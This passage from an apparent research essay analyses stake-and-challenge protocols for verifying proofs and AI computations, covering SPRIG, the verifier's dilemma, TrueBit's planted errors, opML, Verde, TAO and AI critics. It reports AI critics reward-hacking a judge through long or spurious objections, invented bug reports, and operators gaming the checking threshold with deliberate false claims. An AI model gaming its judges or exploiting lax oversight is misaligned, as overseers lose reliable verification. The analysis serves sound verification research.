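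Suppose provers have 10,000 proofs, of which 5,000 are valid. They post 4,588 valid proofs and 2,541 invalid ones. They concede 1,776 of the invalid proofs and bluff on the other 765, or about 30%. The second dispute exposes 710 of the bluffs, and the protocol accepts the other 55. In total, it accepts 4,642 proofs, of which 98.8% are valid.

The formulas behind that percentage reduce to a short expression. For each valid proof that the protocol accepts, the number of invalid ones is

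β₀σ₁ / ((σ₂ + σ₁ + β₁)(B₁ + σ₂ + β₁ + σ₁)),

which is 25/(30 × 70), or 1/84, in the example. The posting threshold has dropped out. A higher threshold keeps out more invalid proofs, but provers then bluff more often on those they do post, and the two effects cancel.

This reliability requires a lot of formal proof. The challenger disputes 92.9% of the replies, so the prover has to write out 4,260 of the 4,588 valid proofs at machine level. That is far from the paper's expectation that disputes would rarely reach this point. Raising the stake on the reply, σ₁, from 5 to 65 would make bluffing riskier, and the challenger would dispute only half of the replies. But the share of accepted proofs that are valid would fall to 97.3%.

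### When the challenger disputes some claims or none

With a smaller stake, the challenger wins too little to make disputing every claim worthwhile. The table shows the equilibrium for six stake sizes, with the other parameters at their baseline values.

| Stake σ₂ | Claims the challenger disputes | Prover posts if P is at least | Accepted proofs that are valid | Valid proofs that are accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
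| 5 | none | 0 | 50% | 100% |
| 10 | 62% | 0.07 | 75% | 99.6% |
| 12 | 78% | 0.15 | 85% | 98% |
| 15 | all | 0.23 | 98.5% | 95% |
| 20 | all | 0.29 | 98.8% | 92% |
| 40 | all | 0.45 | 99.4% | 80% |

The challenger disputes every claim if the stake is above about 14, and none if it is below about 8.7. Between these values, it disputes some claims. If it disputed all of them, provers would post only proofs they were fairly sure of, and disputing would lose money. If it disputed none, provers would post everything, and disputing would make money.

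One inequality in the paper's appendix, as printed, gives a different upper limit. It subtracts the second bounty when the proof is valid, but leaves out the 25 that the challenger wins when a second dispute exposes a bluff. It would rule out constant disputing at a stake of 20 and require a stake of about 33. With the paper's payoffs, the limit is about 14. The game has the same three types of equilibrium either way.

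When the challenger never disputes, posting carries no risk, so provers post every proof and the protocol accepts them all. Half of these proofs are valid, the same share as before posting, so acceptance provides no evidence of validity, even with deposits, deadlines and a perfect proof checker in place.

In the middle range, a reader needs to know how a claim was accepted. With a stake of 10, 53% of accepted claims that nobody disputed are valid, compared with 98% of those that survived at least one dispute. Even with a stake of 20, only 86% of claims that passed after a single reply are valid. The paper therefore recommends judging a claim by its whole history in the protocol.

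To balance the two kinds of error, the paper suggests the smallest stake at which the challenger still disputes everything. A larger stake makes accepted proofs only slightly more reliable, but it discourages more provers with valid proofs. The paper considers wrong acceptances much worse than wrong rejections, because other results may build on a false theorem, while a prover whose valid proof is rejected can rewrite it and try again.

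A stake of 15 leaves little room for error, because the challenger gains only about 0.2 per dispute and the model ignores the cost of reading the proof. If a small cost made the challenger skip some claims, the share of accepted proofs that are valid could fall quickly, as it does at stakes of 12 and 10.

In the journal version, *Smart Proofs via Recursive Information Gathering*, Carré, Gabriel and colleagues (2024) translate SPRIG into a more general game-theoretic model and prove that it has two properties, which they call no spamming and monotonicity. In the 2021 paper, spamming means disputing statements without good grounds, and the bounty is meant to make this unprofitable. That paper's two-player game also has monotone relationships. For example, a prover willing to post at one value of P is willing to post at any higher value, and a larger stake always reduces the total share of proofs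 the protocol accepts. Carré and colleagues also solve a two-player game in the journal version and use it to study how the parameters affect the probabilities of accepting an invalid proof and rejecting a valid one.

### Models as provers and challengers

The 2021 paper suggests using SPRIG as a playground for automated theorem provers. They could start at the bottom of the tree, learning to write or check low-level proofs, and improve by playing. This would suit a model that can fill in a technical step but can't plan a whole proof, since anyone may answer a dispute.

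The suggestion is only a few lines long, and the two-player game doesn't model it. The game's results apply to AI systems only if the models and their operators resemble its players.

### Calibrated beliefs

The prover in the game is calibrated, meaning that 70% of the proofs it rates as 70% likely to be valid are valid, but a model may be overconfident. If a model posted all 10,000 proofs in the example but still recognised an invalid one after a dispute, and nothing else changed, about 107 invalid proofs would be accepted instead of 55. About 97.9% of accepted proofs would still be valid, and the model's operator would bear most of the cost in lost stakes.

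The outcome is worse if the model still treats an invalid proof as valid after a dispute, because it then replies to every dispute. With the same posted proofs as in the baseline and the same rate of second disputes, 181 invalid proofs would get through, and 96.2% of accepted proofs would be valid. A challenger whose strategy accounted for this would dispute every reply, and no invalid proofs would get through.

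Small errors in the challenger's beliefs can matter more. In the baseline, 64% of posted proofs are valid. If the challenger thought that more than 71% were valid, and the prover bluffed at the usual rate, the challenger would expect to lose money on disputes and would stop making them. Acceptance would then be little evidence that a proof was valid, even though the stake was large enough to motivate an accurate challenger.

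*A Protocol for Trustless Verification Under Uncertainty* (2025) has a simpler rule that also depends on an estimated probability. The solver, challenger and verifier must each post a bond greater than the cost of a challenge divided by the estimated probability of an error. If a challenge costs $50 and the estimate is 10%, each bond must be more than $500. If the estimate should have been 1%, each bond should have been more than $5,000.

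The starting assumption that half of all proofs are valid may also be wrong. It roughly matches First Proof's second batch, where 17 of 39 solutions passed. But a strong model working on easier problems would be right much more often, which would make disputes less profitable.

### A prover that knows more than the challenger

The challenger in the game never reads the proof. It can't tell which claims the prover is sure of, so it disputes all of them, and this protects the reader.

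Suppose the challenger also knew P. With a stake of 20, it would dispute a claim only if P were below about 0.69. Claims with a higher P would go undisputed, although 16% of them would be invalid. Overall, about 90% of accepted proofs would be valid, compared with 98.8% when the challenger doesn't know P.

This could happen if the same model played both roles. In Le Duc and Liberti's *At the Limits of Computability* (2026), gpt-5 drafts informal proofs about Turing machines, then scores each one for correctness and format and returns its criticisms. The system accepts a proof only when both scores are perfect. An evaluator of this kind may estimate P much as the prover does, so if the prover is confidently wrong, the evaluator may be too.

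A challenger that can find flaws for itself would be more useful than one that can't, because it could save its bounties for bad proofs. The SPRIG paper studies a one-level game in which the challenger can pay for private information about the proof. That game can have several equilibria, which makes its outcome hard to predict.

The game also treats a proof as a single item, so a dispute about an invalid proof always hits the flaw, but in SPRIG itself the challenger has to choose which statement to dispute. Suppose one of ten statements is false, the prover can defend the other nine, and the challenger knows there is a flaw but not where. Disputing all ten statements would win the stake of 20 but lose nine bounties of 5, for a net loss of 25. Disputing one statement at random would lose 2.5 on average. Stakes and bounties don't solve the problem of obfuscated arguments unless the stake is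 large enough to cover the bounties lost by disputing every statement.

### Risk and losses

The challenger's first dispute in the baseline resembles a bet with about a 75% chance of losing 5 and a 25% chance of winning 20. A risk-neutral player takes it because it gains about 1.2 on average. A person with little money might reasonably refuse unless the stake were larger. Risk neutrality is a better assumption for companies that run models on thousands of proofs, because they can average out their wins and losses. Whether it fits a model that places its own deposits would depend on the model's training and instructions.

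Someone must also bear the loss of a stake. During training, a reward can replace money, but after training only the operator bears the loss. In the prover-estimator debate of Brown-Cohen and colleagues, for example, the protocol draws a random yes or no using the probability the estimator stated, and gives the prover a small reward if the draw matches the prover's answer.

The operator may gain much more from publicity than it can lose in stakes. If acceptance after a dispute were worth 1,000 instead of 40, and the stake were still 20, a prover would post any proof with at least a 1.9% chance of being valid. In equilibrium, the challenger would dispute 99.5% of the replies, which would still protect readers. But the stake would keep out almost no bad proofs, and almost every valid one would need a machine-level version.

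If one company runs both the prover and the only challenger, the stake only moves between its own accounts. SPRIG lets people take part anonymously, so outsiders might not know.

### A cheap route to machine-level proof

In the game, a prover with a valid proof can produce a machine-level version at no cost. Suppose instead that writing one costs 80. In the baseline, the prover would receive 50 for it, for a net loss of 30, but would lose only 25 by giving up. Once the cost exceeds 75, valid and invalid proofs both fail at the last step, so the result no longer distinguishes them.

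The program that checks the final proof already exists. In a benchmark from *Interactive Proofs as a Unified Framework for Evaluating and Leveraging Verifiable Proof* (2026), a model submits a Lean file with a proof of a fixed statement. A separate program, which the model can't change, compiles the file, checks that it proves the right statement and uses Lean to list the axioms the proof depends on. The benchmark accepts the proof only if there are none. The test is a single step, with no challenger and no exchange of messages.

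Writing the proof is harder. *Hilbert*, a paper from Apple, reports that models specialised in formal proofs solve substantially fewer problems than general models that reason in ordinary language. Its system combines both kinds of model with a proof checker and a tool that searches for known theorems. When the formal model can't prove a statement, the system splits it into smaller goals, much as a prover in SPRIG answers a dispute. Le Duc and Liberti's slow translations into Lean also suggest that formal proofs are hard to write.

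If formal proofs became very cheap, readers could demand one at the start and wouldn't need a challenger to check the reasoning. SPRIG is most useful when formalising one disputed branch is affordable but formalising the whole proof is not. But in the baseline game most valid proofs reach machine level, so the savings would have to come from undisputed branches, which the game does not model.

### Systems that use parts of the idea

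No one appears to have published a deployment of SPRIG or an experiment in which people or models play it. The percentages above are properties of the two-player game rather than measurements of how real participants behave.

The closest working system for mathematics is Proofgold, a blockchain with a built-in proof checker. People can publish conjectures and earn bounties by proving them, and the first 5,000 blocks automatically placed bounties on randomly generated statements. According to *Exploring Formal Math on the Blockchain* (2025), participants had resolved 2,836 of the 13,142 bounties by April 2025, or about 22%. A Proofgold bounty rewards whoever proves a statement, whereas a SPRIG bounty is the challenger's deposit. Proofgold's checker can settle each submission directly, so its record doesn't show whether people would pay to dispute an incomplete proof.

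*Agora* (2024) describes a system that pays outsiders for difficult theorem-proving tasks in software verification and checks their solutions with a much simpler program. The paper notes that ordinary bug bounties reward people only for finding bugs, although users also need to know when there are none. SPRIG has a similar gap, because a challenger who reads a sound proof and does not challenge it earns nothing.

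*Optimistic TEE-Rollups* (2025) applies bonded challenges to AI models. A challenger reruns a model on the same input and posts a bond if the output differs. The two parties then narrow the dispute as in the million-step example, first to one layer of the model and then to one matrix multiplication within it. This settles whether the operator ran the stated model correctly. But a correctly run model can still write an invalid proof, and SPRIG's challengers would have to find that kind of error.

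## Why a paid challenger may stop checking

In SPRIG's two-player game, the challenger can read a proof for free. Real challengers spend computing time or an expert's hours on every claim they check, and they earn a reward only when they find an error. If their challenges deter all cheating, they find no errors and lose money by checking. They then stop checking, which makes cheating profitable again.

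Teutsch and Reitwießner attribute this problem, the verifier's dilemma, to Luu, Teutsch, Kulkarni and Saxena, who described it for blockchains in *Demystifying Incentives in the Consensus Computer* (2015). On the blockchains they studied, computers called miners race to add the next batch of transactions and win new coins, and are also supposed to check each other's batches without pay. A miner that checks thoroughly falls behind in the race, but skipping the checks risks building on an invalid batch and losing that work.

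This problem had already appeared among Bitcoin miners by 4 July 2015, when the ledger split into conflicting versions. A week later, Wilcox (2015), in *SPV Mining reveals a problematic incentive issue*, cited an official alert that a large portion of miners had been skipping verification, which allowed the invalid versions to persist.

The dilemma also affects schemes for proving that a company trained a model as it claims. According to *Proof-of-Learning with Incentive Security* (2024), earlier schemes typically guard against dishonest provers but assume that the verifiers are honest. *It Takes Two* (2024) proves that if verifiers report only pass or fail, no payment scheme has an equilibrium in which the prover is always honest and the verifiers always check.

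### How often each side cheats and checks

The remaining equilibrium is mixed, meaning that each side varies its behaviour at random. Suppose the challenger pays c to check a claim, finds the error in a false claim with probability d, and earns a reward R for finding it. The prover gains g if a false claim stands and loses S if the claim is rejected.

If the prover cheats with probability p, a check earns p × d × R on average. The challenger is indifferent between checking and not checking when this equals c, which happens when p = c/(dR). It would check every claim if the prover cheated more often than that, and none if the prover cheated less often.

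If the challenger checks with probability q, and a check catches a false claim with probability d, then a false claim is caught with probability qd. A prover that gains g if its false claim survives and loses S if it is caught is indifferent between cheating and honesty when (1 − qd) × g = qd × S, so q = g/(d(g + S)).

With c = 1, R = 50, d = 0.5, g = 10 and S = 90, the prover cheats on 4% of claims and the challenger checks 20%. Out of 10,000 claims, 400 are false. The challenger checks 2,000 claims, including 80 of the false ones, and finds the error in 40. The other 360 false claims, 3.6% of all claims, are accepted. Both sides break even. The challenger spends 2,000 on checks and wins 2,000 in rewards, while the prover gains 3,600 from the false claims that are accepted and loses 3,600 on the ones that are caught.

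### Why a larger stake doesn't reduce cheating

The stake S doesn't appear in the formula for cheating, and the reward R doesn't appear in the formula for checking, because each side's behaviour has to keep the other side indifferent. If only S rises, the prover would stop cheating at the old rate of checking, so the challenger checks less until cheating is as tempting as before.

| Change to the example | Prover cheats | Challenger checks | False and accepted |
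|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4% | 20% | 3.6% |
| S rises from 90 to 990 | 4% | 2% | 3.96% |
| S rises to 180 and R to 100 | 2% | 10.5% | 1.9% |
| c falls from 1 to 0.5 | 2% | 20% | 1.8% |
| d rises from 0.5 to 1 | 2% | 10% | 1.8% |

A larger stake helps if part of it goes to the challenger as a larger reward. Cheaper or more skilful checking also helps, which is a reason to use AI challengers. But the equilibrium exists only if the challenger is skilful enough. If d were 0.05, even a challenger who always checked would catch only one false claim in twenty, so the prover would gain 5 on average from each false claim and would cheat every time.

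Mamageishvili and Felten's *Incentive Schemes for Rollup Validators* (2023) studies a version in which the challenger wins the prover's whole stake for catching a false claim and loses its own deposit if one gets through. In their example, a check costs $1, a successful false claim steals $1 billion, the prover's stake is $1 million and the challenger's deposit is $100,000. The challenger checks 99.9% of claims, and only about one claim in 1.1 billion is both false and unchecked. Each of those loses $1 billion, so the expected loss is still about 91 cents per claim, almost as much as a check costs.

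According to the formula, a stake ten times as large would make cheating rarer but also reduce checking to 99%, and failures would become about 8% more likely. Only stakes above $10 million would make failures rarer again.

### More challengers, more cheating

Adding challengers may not help either. In Mamageishvili and Felten's model, the chance that at least one challenger checks a claim stays the same as challengers are added, because each checks less often. Challengers who find the same error also split the reward, so the prover can cheat more often before checking becomes profitable. With twelve challengers, each checks about 44% of claims, and false claims get through almost four times as often as with one. (The paper prints a failure rate of 3.4 in a million, but its formula gives 3.4 in a billion.) Mamageishvili and Felten therefore recommend as few challengers as possible, with some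 spares in case one goes offline.

Liu and Zeng (2025), in *Games in Public Announcement*, recommend using more challengers. In their model, challengers share a fixed payment for each accepted block of transactions, and idle challengers lose part of their deposits if someone else exposes a false block. Adding challengers means that an idle one earns less and runs more risk of losing part of its deposit, which can outweigh the smaller share of the reward. They also plot a case in which a larger stake for the prover increases the system's losses. The best number of challengers and the best stake therefore depend on what idle challengers earn or lose under the rules.

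### Models that err at a fixed rate

The equilibrium assumes that the prover chooses when to cheat. A model that makes honest mistakes doesn't make more of them when nobody is checking. If its error rate is fixed and exceeds c/(dR), which is 4% in the example, checking is profitable and the challenger checks every claim.

Below this threshold, nobody checks, so a better model can leave readers worse off. At an error rate of 5%, the challenger checks everything and catches half the errors, so 2.5% of claims are false and accepted. If the model's error rate falls to 3%, the challenger stops checking, and the full 3% are accepted. To make checking worthwhile again, the reward would have to rise from 50 to more than 66.67. At an error rate of 0.1%, it would have to exceed 2,000. *It Takes Two* points out that no bounded reward covers the cost of checking as the error rate approaches zero.

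Raising the stake doesn't change a fixed error rate, although it may persuade the model's operator to withhold doubtful claims. An operator could also exploit the threshold by deliberately making 3% of its claims false. The challenger would then lose money by checking, and the operator would gain 0.3 per claim with no risk of being caught. In their paper on *opML*, a system for running AI models under a challenge protocol, Conway, So and colleagues (2024) describe the same strategy as the worst form of the dilemma.

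### Could a trained critic lose effort too?

A critic in training receives a reward instead of money, but the reward can also encourage it to stop checking. Suppose training rewards each right verdict equally and 2% of claims are wrong. The earlier challenger, which disputes 80% of wrong claims and 10% of correct ones, would be right 89.8% of the time, while a critic that accepts every claim unread would be right 98% of the time. The earlier challenger would score higher only if more than one claim in nine were wrong.

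Irving and colleagues had a similar worry, that honest debaters would lose the skill of exposing lies. Both worries are predictions about training rather than measurements. Kirchner and colleagues guard against the problem by having a sneaky prover supply new false solutions in every round.

The experiments with untrained verifiers show that effort can vary, but they don't link it to the prover's error rate. Haiku missed fewer wrong answers when its instructions required at least one challenge. Flash-Lite hadn't become lenient, since it disputed many of the Gemini prover's right answers even though that prover was rarely wrong. A model that sees each question in a fresh conversation can't observe that errors are rare, but one that remembers past verdicts or trains on them could learn this.

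### Planted errors

*How to verify computation with a rational network* (2016) proposed rewards for finding errors and penalties for false alarms. Such rewards attract checkers only while there are errors to find, so TrueBit deliberately introduces some. For about one task in a thousand, chosen at random, it pays the solver for a wrong answer and penalises a correct one. The solver prepares both answers before learning which to submit. A challenger who reports a forced error wins a large jackpot.

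In the 4% example, planting errors in slightly more than 4% of claims would make it worthwhile to check every claim at the existing reward of 50. Planting them in one claim per thousand would require a reward of more than 2,000. Either way, the rewards would cost slightly more than 1 per claim, and one check costs 1. Planted errors pay for checking without relying on real fraud, but they don't make it cheaper. Since the challenger now checks everything, a prover who cheats loses 40 on average.

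Mamageishvili and Felten find the same threshold in their model. They add that an ordinary prover would lose money by planting errors, so the system's designer has to plant them.

TrueBit funds the jackpots with a tax on each task. Teutsch and Reitwießner estimate the tax at 500% to 5,000% of the cost of the computation. One careful challenger would be enough in theory, but they want a safety margin. They also expect people to demand more for rare jackpots than for steady pay.

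The jackpots also encourage fraud, and Teutsch and Reitwießner call forced errors TrueBit's "Achilles' heel". A solver could tell a friend which answer is wrong. It could also submit an unforced error and challenge it under another name. If it lost a deposit of 10 ether (Ethereum's currency) and won an expected jackpot of 1,000, it would gain 990 without anyone checking anything. TrueBit therefore sets deposits above the expected jackpot and sharply reduces the total payout when several challengers report the same error.

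Planted errors are harder to design for proofs and contracts than for computations. Any wrong output can serve as a planted error in a computation, because a challenger who reruns the computation will catch every wrong output. In a proof, a planted wrong sign may be much easier to spot than a natural gap in the argument. Haiku, for example, caught Sonnet's deliberate errors more often than its unintentional ones. A challenger could collect the rewards for easy planted errors and still miss most of the real ones.

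### Random audits

A client can also commit to checking a random share of claims itself, whether or not it expects to find anything. In the example, a prover stops cheating if the client audits slightly more than 20% of claims. The audits cost about 0.2 per claim, a fifth of the cost of checking every claim.

*Incentive Non-Compatibility of Optimistic Rollups* (2023) proves that random checks can keep a profit-seeking prover honest, but finds that they save little over checking every time. The savings depend on how the stake compares with the possible gain. In Mamageishvili and Felten's example, the gain is a thousand times the stake, so an auditor would have to check more than 99.9% of claims. A stake as large as the possible gain would lower this to 50%.

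Here a larger stake does help, because the auditor has promised not to check less in response. But the promise has to be credible. Once the prover is honest, the auditor can save money by quietly skipping audits, which is the verifier's dilemma again. Audits also don't deter honest mistakes. If a model errs at a fixed rate, auditing 20% of its claims with d = 0.5 removes only a tenth of the errors.

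### Proof that the check was done

Another remedy pays or penalises challengers for the work itself. According to *Proof of Diligence* (2024), Arbitrum's designers proposed an attention game that could punish verifiers for failing to take part. Conway and colleagues use one in opML:

1. The prover runs the model and publishes a hash of its own address together with the result, but keeps the result secret.
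2. Each challenger runs the model and hashes its own address together with the result. If this hash is below a set threshold, the challenger has to respond before a deadline.
3. The prover reveals the result, and anyone can dispute it as usual.
4. If the result stands, any challenger who failed to respond when required, or responded incorrectly, loses a deposit G.

A challenger can't tell whether it has to respond unless it knows the result. If the probability of having to respond is t, an idle challenger loses t × G on average. Checking is the better choice when t × G is more than c, even if the prover never cheats.

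Conway and colleagues estimate that the test adds about $0.002 in interest and transaction fees to a language-model request that takes $0.001 of computation, assuming a $1 deposit and a one in a thousand chance of having to respond. At exactly these values, the expected penalty for not checking equals the cost of checking, so the deposit would have to be slightly larger to make checking worthwhile.

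A lazy challenger might still copy the result from someone else. To prevent this, *A Predictable Incentive Mechanism for TrueBit* requires a "proof of independent execution". Each party records the machine's state at every step together with a secret, commits to the records in a Merkle tree and reveals one chosen at random. Copying another party's records doesn't work because they contain the wrong secret. *Looking for Attention* (2025) proposes randomised attention tests for rollup validators, and notes that even severe penalties for fraud don't by themselves give a validator a reason to keep checking.

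These tests work because a challenger checks a computation by reproducing it, which produces a specific result it can show as proof that it did the work. A referee who reads a proof carefully and finds no error has no such result to show. The referee could write a report, but a model can write a plausible one without having followed the argument.

### How small a loss a party may ignore

A challenger may not bother to check if checking gains it only a fraction of a cent, even when checking is the better choice in theory. The utility gap, from the theory of rational proofs, measures such margins.

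In a rational proof, the verifier pays the prover under a rule that rewards the correct answer most. Azar and Micali introduced the idea in 2012. *Rational Proofs with Multiple Provers* (2015) reports their result that one such prover can settle exactly the problems in PSPACE, as in classical interactive proofs. In *Efficient Rational Proofs with Strong Utility-Gap Guarantees*, Chen, McCauley and Singh (2018) say that a protocol has utility gap u if a wrong answer costs the prover at least 1/u, with payments scaled to a fixed range such as 0 to 1.

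A smaller u therefore gives a stronger guarantee. If the maximum payment is $100 and u is 10, a wrong answer costs at least $10. If u is a million, the guaranteed loss is a hundredth of a cent. Suppose finding the right answer takes $1 of computing time and a wrong one costs nothing to produce. The guarantee then makes the work worthwhile only if u is below 100. Prover-estimator debate has a similar weakness, because occasional wrong answers reduce the prover's payoff very little.

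In *Non-Cooperative Rational Interactive Proofs* (Chen, McCauley and Singh, 2017), the client pays one prover to check another. The question is whether three colours are enough to colour the points of a network so that no line joins two points of the same colour:

1. The prover answers yes or no. It gets $1 for "no", and for "yes" it has to supply a colouring.
2. A second prover, acting as challenger, says whether the colouring is valid. If it says yes, it gets $1 and the prover gets $2.
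3. If it says no, it has to name a line whose ends have the same colour, and the client checks those two points. If the objection is right, the challenger gets $2 and the prover nothing. If it is wrong, the prover gets $2 and the challenger nothing.

The challenger earns $1 more by exposing a bad colouring than by approving it, and $1 more by approving a good one than by disputing it. A prover that expects the challenger to follow these incentives does best to answer truthfully.

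However, the model gives both parties unlimited free computing power. Suppose it costs the challenger five cents to read a colouring. If the prover is always truthful, the challenger can approve everything unread and collect $1 each time. Reading pays only if more than 5% of the colourings are bad, since catching a bad one earns an extra $1. This is the c/(dR) threshold again, with c = 0.05, d = 1 and R = 1. The utility gap measures whether a loss is large enough to notice, but it doesn't include the cost of checking, which has to be added separately.

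### Disputes over a model's computation

For a claim such as "this model gave this output", a challenger can rerun the model and catch every discrepancy, so d is close to 1. But c is then the full cost of running the model, because the halving procedure saves work only for the arbiter.

Conway and colleagues built opML to settle such disputes on a blockchain. A simple version would translate the whole model into instructions for a small virtual machine that the arbiter can imitate. But their virtual machine has at most 4 GB of memory, and the seven-billion-parameter version of LLaMA takes about 26 GB. The virtual machine also can't use a graphics processor (GPU), which can be tens or hundreds of times faster.

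The dispute therefore has two phases. In the first, the parties treat the model as a network of large operations, such as matrix multiplications, run these on ordinary hardware, and find the first one on which they disagree. In the second, they translate only that operation into virtual-machine instructions and keep halving the list until one instruction is left for the arbiter.

opML relies on at least one validator being honest. Conway and colleagues calculate that with ten validators, each with a 50% chance of being malicious, this holds 99.9% of the time. The calculation assumes that validators go wrong independently, but the cost of checking gives all of them the same reason to stop. This is why opML needs the attention test.

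According to *Optimistic TEE-Rollups*, opML's challenge period typically lasts a week, like a rollup's, and a dispute requires a full record of the model's computation, which may reveal a user's prompt.

*Verde* (Arun, St. Arnaud et al., 2025) extends this kind of dispute to training. A client gives the same job to two or more companies, at least one of which must be honest. If their results differ, a referee with little computing power compares hashes of the companies' checkpoints, which are copies of the model saved during training. The companies rerun the stretch before the first mismatch, saving checkpoints more often, until they have isolated one training step. They then compare hashes for each operation in that step.

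The referee examines the first operation on which the companies differ. If they disagree about which operation comes next, it consults the client's description of the model. If they disagree about an input, it asks for a Merkle proof of where the input came from. If they disagree only about the output, it runs the operation itself, which takes about a hundredth of the resources needed to run the model.

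With 20 checkpoints per round, the companies repeat less than 6% of the training in a dispute, and the checkpoints for an eight-billion-parameter model take up a few hundred gigabytes. Using 100 checkpoints reduces the repeated training to less than 1.1% but increases the storage needed to a few terabytes.

### When honest machines disagree

These procedures rely on two honest runs giving identical results, but two honest runs of an AI model often differ. Computers round after each arithmetic operation, so the order of additions can change the result. With rounding to three digits, 100 + 0.4 gives 100, and adding another 0.4 still gives 100. Adding the two 0.4s first gives 0.8, and 100 + 0.8 rounds to 101.

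GPUs split long sums among many processors, and different chips combine the parts in different orders. As *DiFR* (2025) explains, the order can also change on a single machine, because it depends on how many requests the server is handling at once. Any resulting difference in the output changes the hash completely, so an honest challenger could dispute an honest result, or fail an attention test despite having done the work.

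*Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) describes three solutions. opML uses one of them, which is to replace ordinary decimal arithmetic with fixed-point numbers. These behave like whole numbers and give the same sum in any order. Conway and colleagues say the replacement may make the model slightly less accurate. opML also uses software that imitates ordinary arithmetic and gives identical results on every machine.

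Verde keeps ordinary arithmetic but fixes the order of operations. Its library, RepOps, still runs independent sums in parallel but adds up the terms of each sum in a set order. Arun and colleagues measured how much longer this takes than standard software:

| Model | GPU | Extra time to run | Extra time to train |
|---|---|---|---|
| DistilBERT (66 million parameters) | T4, 16 GB | 74% | 258% |
| DistilBERT | A100, 40 GB | 84% | 312% |
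| Llama, 1 billion parameters | T4, 16 GB | 218% | 374% |
| Llama, 1 billion parameters | A100, 40 GB | 58% | 67% |
| Llama, 8 billion parameters | A100, 80 GB | 98% | 126% (fine-tuning only) |

Since at least two companies train the model, training the one-billion-parameter Llama on the larger GPU takes about 3.3 times as much computation as one ordinary run. Arun and colleagues estimate that a cryptographic proof takes at least 10,000 times as much computation as the original run. But RepOps works only on single GPUs and at 32-bit precision, while developers usually train large models on many GPUs and at lower precision.

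The third solution is to accept small differences. *TAO* (Yao, Su and colleagues, 2025) sets a tolerance for each operation in a model, and a challenger disputes a result only if it falls outside that tolerance. The parties then narrow the dispute to one operation. The prover can use any hardware, and in tests with the language model Qwen3-8B, TAO added 0.3% to the prover's running time when the result was not disputed. A challenger still has to rerun the model.

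A tolerance gives a dishonest prover some room to alter the output. Yao and colleagues tested attacks that made many small changes, each within the tolerance. With tolerances based on the theoretical worst-case rounding error, up to 2.4% of attacks on Qwen3-8B succeeded. Tolerances based on measured differences between GPUs were 100 to 1,000 times tighter. No attack succeeded against these, and no honest result fell outside them.

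The measured limits are tighter but require more trust. An arbiter can calculate the theoretical limit for the last disputed operation on its own, but TAO applies the measured limits by having a committee rerun the operation and vote. Most of the committee has to be honest, whereas Verde needs only one honest company.

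## Challengers that dispute correct claims

A challenger can dispute a correct result by mistake. Its chip may round differently from the prover's, a model may misread a step of a proof, or a referee may expect more detail than the author gave. Better models and clearer standards reduce these errors.

Other false alarms come from the challenger's incentives. A model that was rewarded in training for reporting flaws may report flaws that don't exist. A challenger may also dispute a claim it believes is correct because it benefits if the claim is delayed or rejected, for example when a rival wants credit for the same theorem. Greater skill doesn't prevent these false alarms and may make the invented flaws more convincing.

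### A critic trained to find bugs

OpenAI trained a model called CriticGPT to find mistakes in code written by ChatGPT (McAleese, Pokorny et al., *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, 2024). Contractors inserted subtle bugs into ChatGPT's answers and checked that an existing critic missed each bug at least once in three tries. They then rated several critiques of the altered code. OpenAI trained a reward model to predict these ratings, then trained CriticGPT to write critiques that the reward model would score highly.

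CriticGPT caught more of the inserted bugs than contractors who typically spent about 50 minutes reviewing each answer. On mistakes that ChatGPT had made itself, raters preferred the models' critiques to human ones 63% of the time. But CriticGPT also reported nonexistent bugs and trivial complaints much more often than people did, though less often than ChatGPT. McAleese and colleagues call the rate "still quite high".

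They found that a critique with more complaints is more likely to include the real bug, and also more likely to include an invented one. To control this trade-off, they generated 28 candidate critiques for each answer and picked the one with the highest total of

reward model's score + λ × number of passages criticised.

Suppose a critique's total is its reward model score plus λ for every passage it criticises. One critique scores 2.0 and criticises two passages, while another scores 1.4 and criticises five. With λ = 0.1 the totals are 2.2 and 1.9, so the short critique wins. With λ = 0.3 they are 2.6 and 2.9, and the long one wins. The λ term adds the same amount for every complaint, real or invented, so only the reward model's score can penalise an invented one. McAleese and colleagues didn't know which λ would be best for training other models, because comparing settings would have required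 a separate and very expensive training run for each.

Contractors who edited CriticGPT's critiques often deleted comments. They caught about as many bugs as the model did alone and reported fewer that didn't exist, which was a better balance between catching bugs and inventing them than the model could achieve by itself.

McAleese and colleagues also ran CriticGPT on ChatGPT training answers that a reviewer had rated flawless. When it reported a problem, a person reviewed the answer alongside the critique, and in 24% of these cases agreed that the answer deserved a substantially lower rating. Second reviewers who saw no critique rated only 6% of the "flawless" answers that poorly. The remaining 76% may not all have been false alarms, since some complaints may have been correct but minor. Some of the 24% may also have been false alarms that persuaded the reviewer.

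OpenAI later deployed a code reviewer that checks every change its programmers propose, and more than 80% of their reactions to it are positive, according to *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale* (Trębacz, 2025). *Deploying Agentic Code Review at Scale with GPT-5 Codex* (ZenML, 2025), a second-hand summary, reports that OpenAI chose to limit false alarms even if the reviewer missed more bugs, and that programmers changed their code after 52.7% of its comments. Neither figure measures how many comments were correct, because programmers may ignore a correct comment or act on a wrong one.

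### A critic paid to win

In debate training, the critic can receive as much reward for getting a correct solution rejected as for exposing a wrong one. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026), in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, trained a single model from Google's Gemini family to solve mathematics problems and to criticise the solutions. A weaker model acted as judge and voted eight times on each solution. If six votes favoured the solution, the solver received a reward of 0.75 and the critic 0.25. The critic's reward is therefore close to 0 if it truthfully confirms a correct solution and the judge believes it, but can reach 1 if it persuades the judge to reject the solution.

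In early runs, the critiques became much longer and the critic won on almost every problem, because the judge tended to favour long texts. Kenton and colleagues think debate training probably leads to this kind of exploitation unless the rules restrict the players. They limited critiques to 150 words and reduced the reward for any excess.

With the limit in place, the judge's verdicts remained about as reliable as before for much of the training, but they got steadily worse when the solver trained against the same judge without a critic. The solver's accuracy peaked at 74.7% with the critic, 72.6% without it, and 77.3% when the reward came from the known answers. Debate closed about 45% of the gap between training without a critic and training on known answers.

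The length limit makes it harder for a critic to win through length alone, but it doesn't change the reward for defeating a correct solution. It also leaves an honest critic less room to explain a subtle error. Kenton and colleagues cite a similar experiment by Wells and colleagues in which the solver became more accurate, but the critic learned to exploit the judge with spurious objections.

### DeepSeekMath-V2 and checks on the critique

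Another model can check whether the flaws a challenger reports are real. *DeepSeekMath-V2* (Shao, Luo and colleagues, 2025) used this approach to train a DeepSeek model to write and check proofs in ordinary language. Li and colleagues compare the method to debate, because one model criticises a proof and another criticises the critique.

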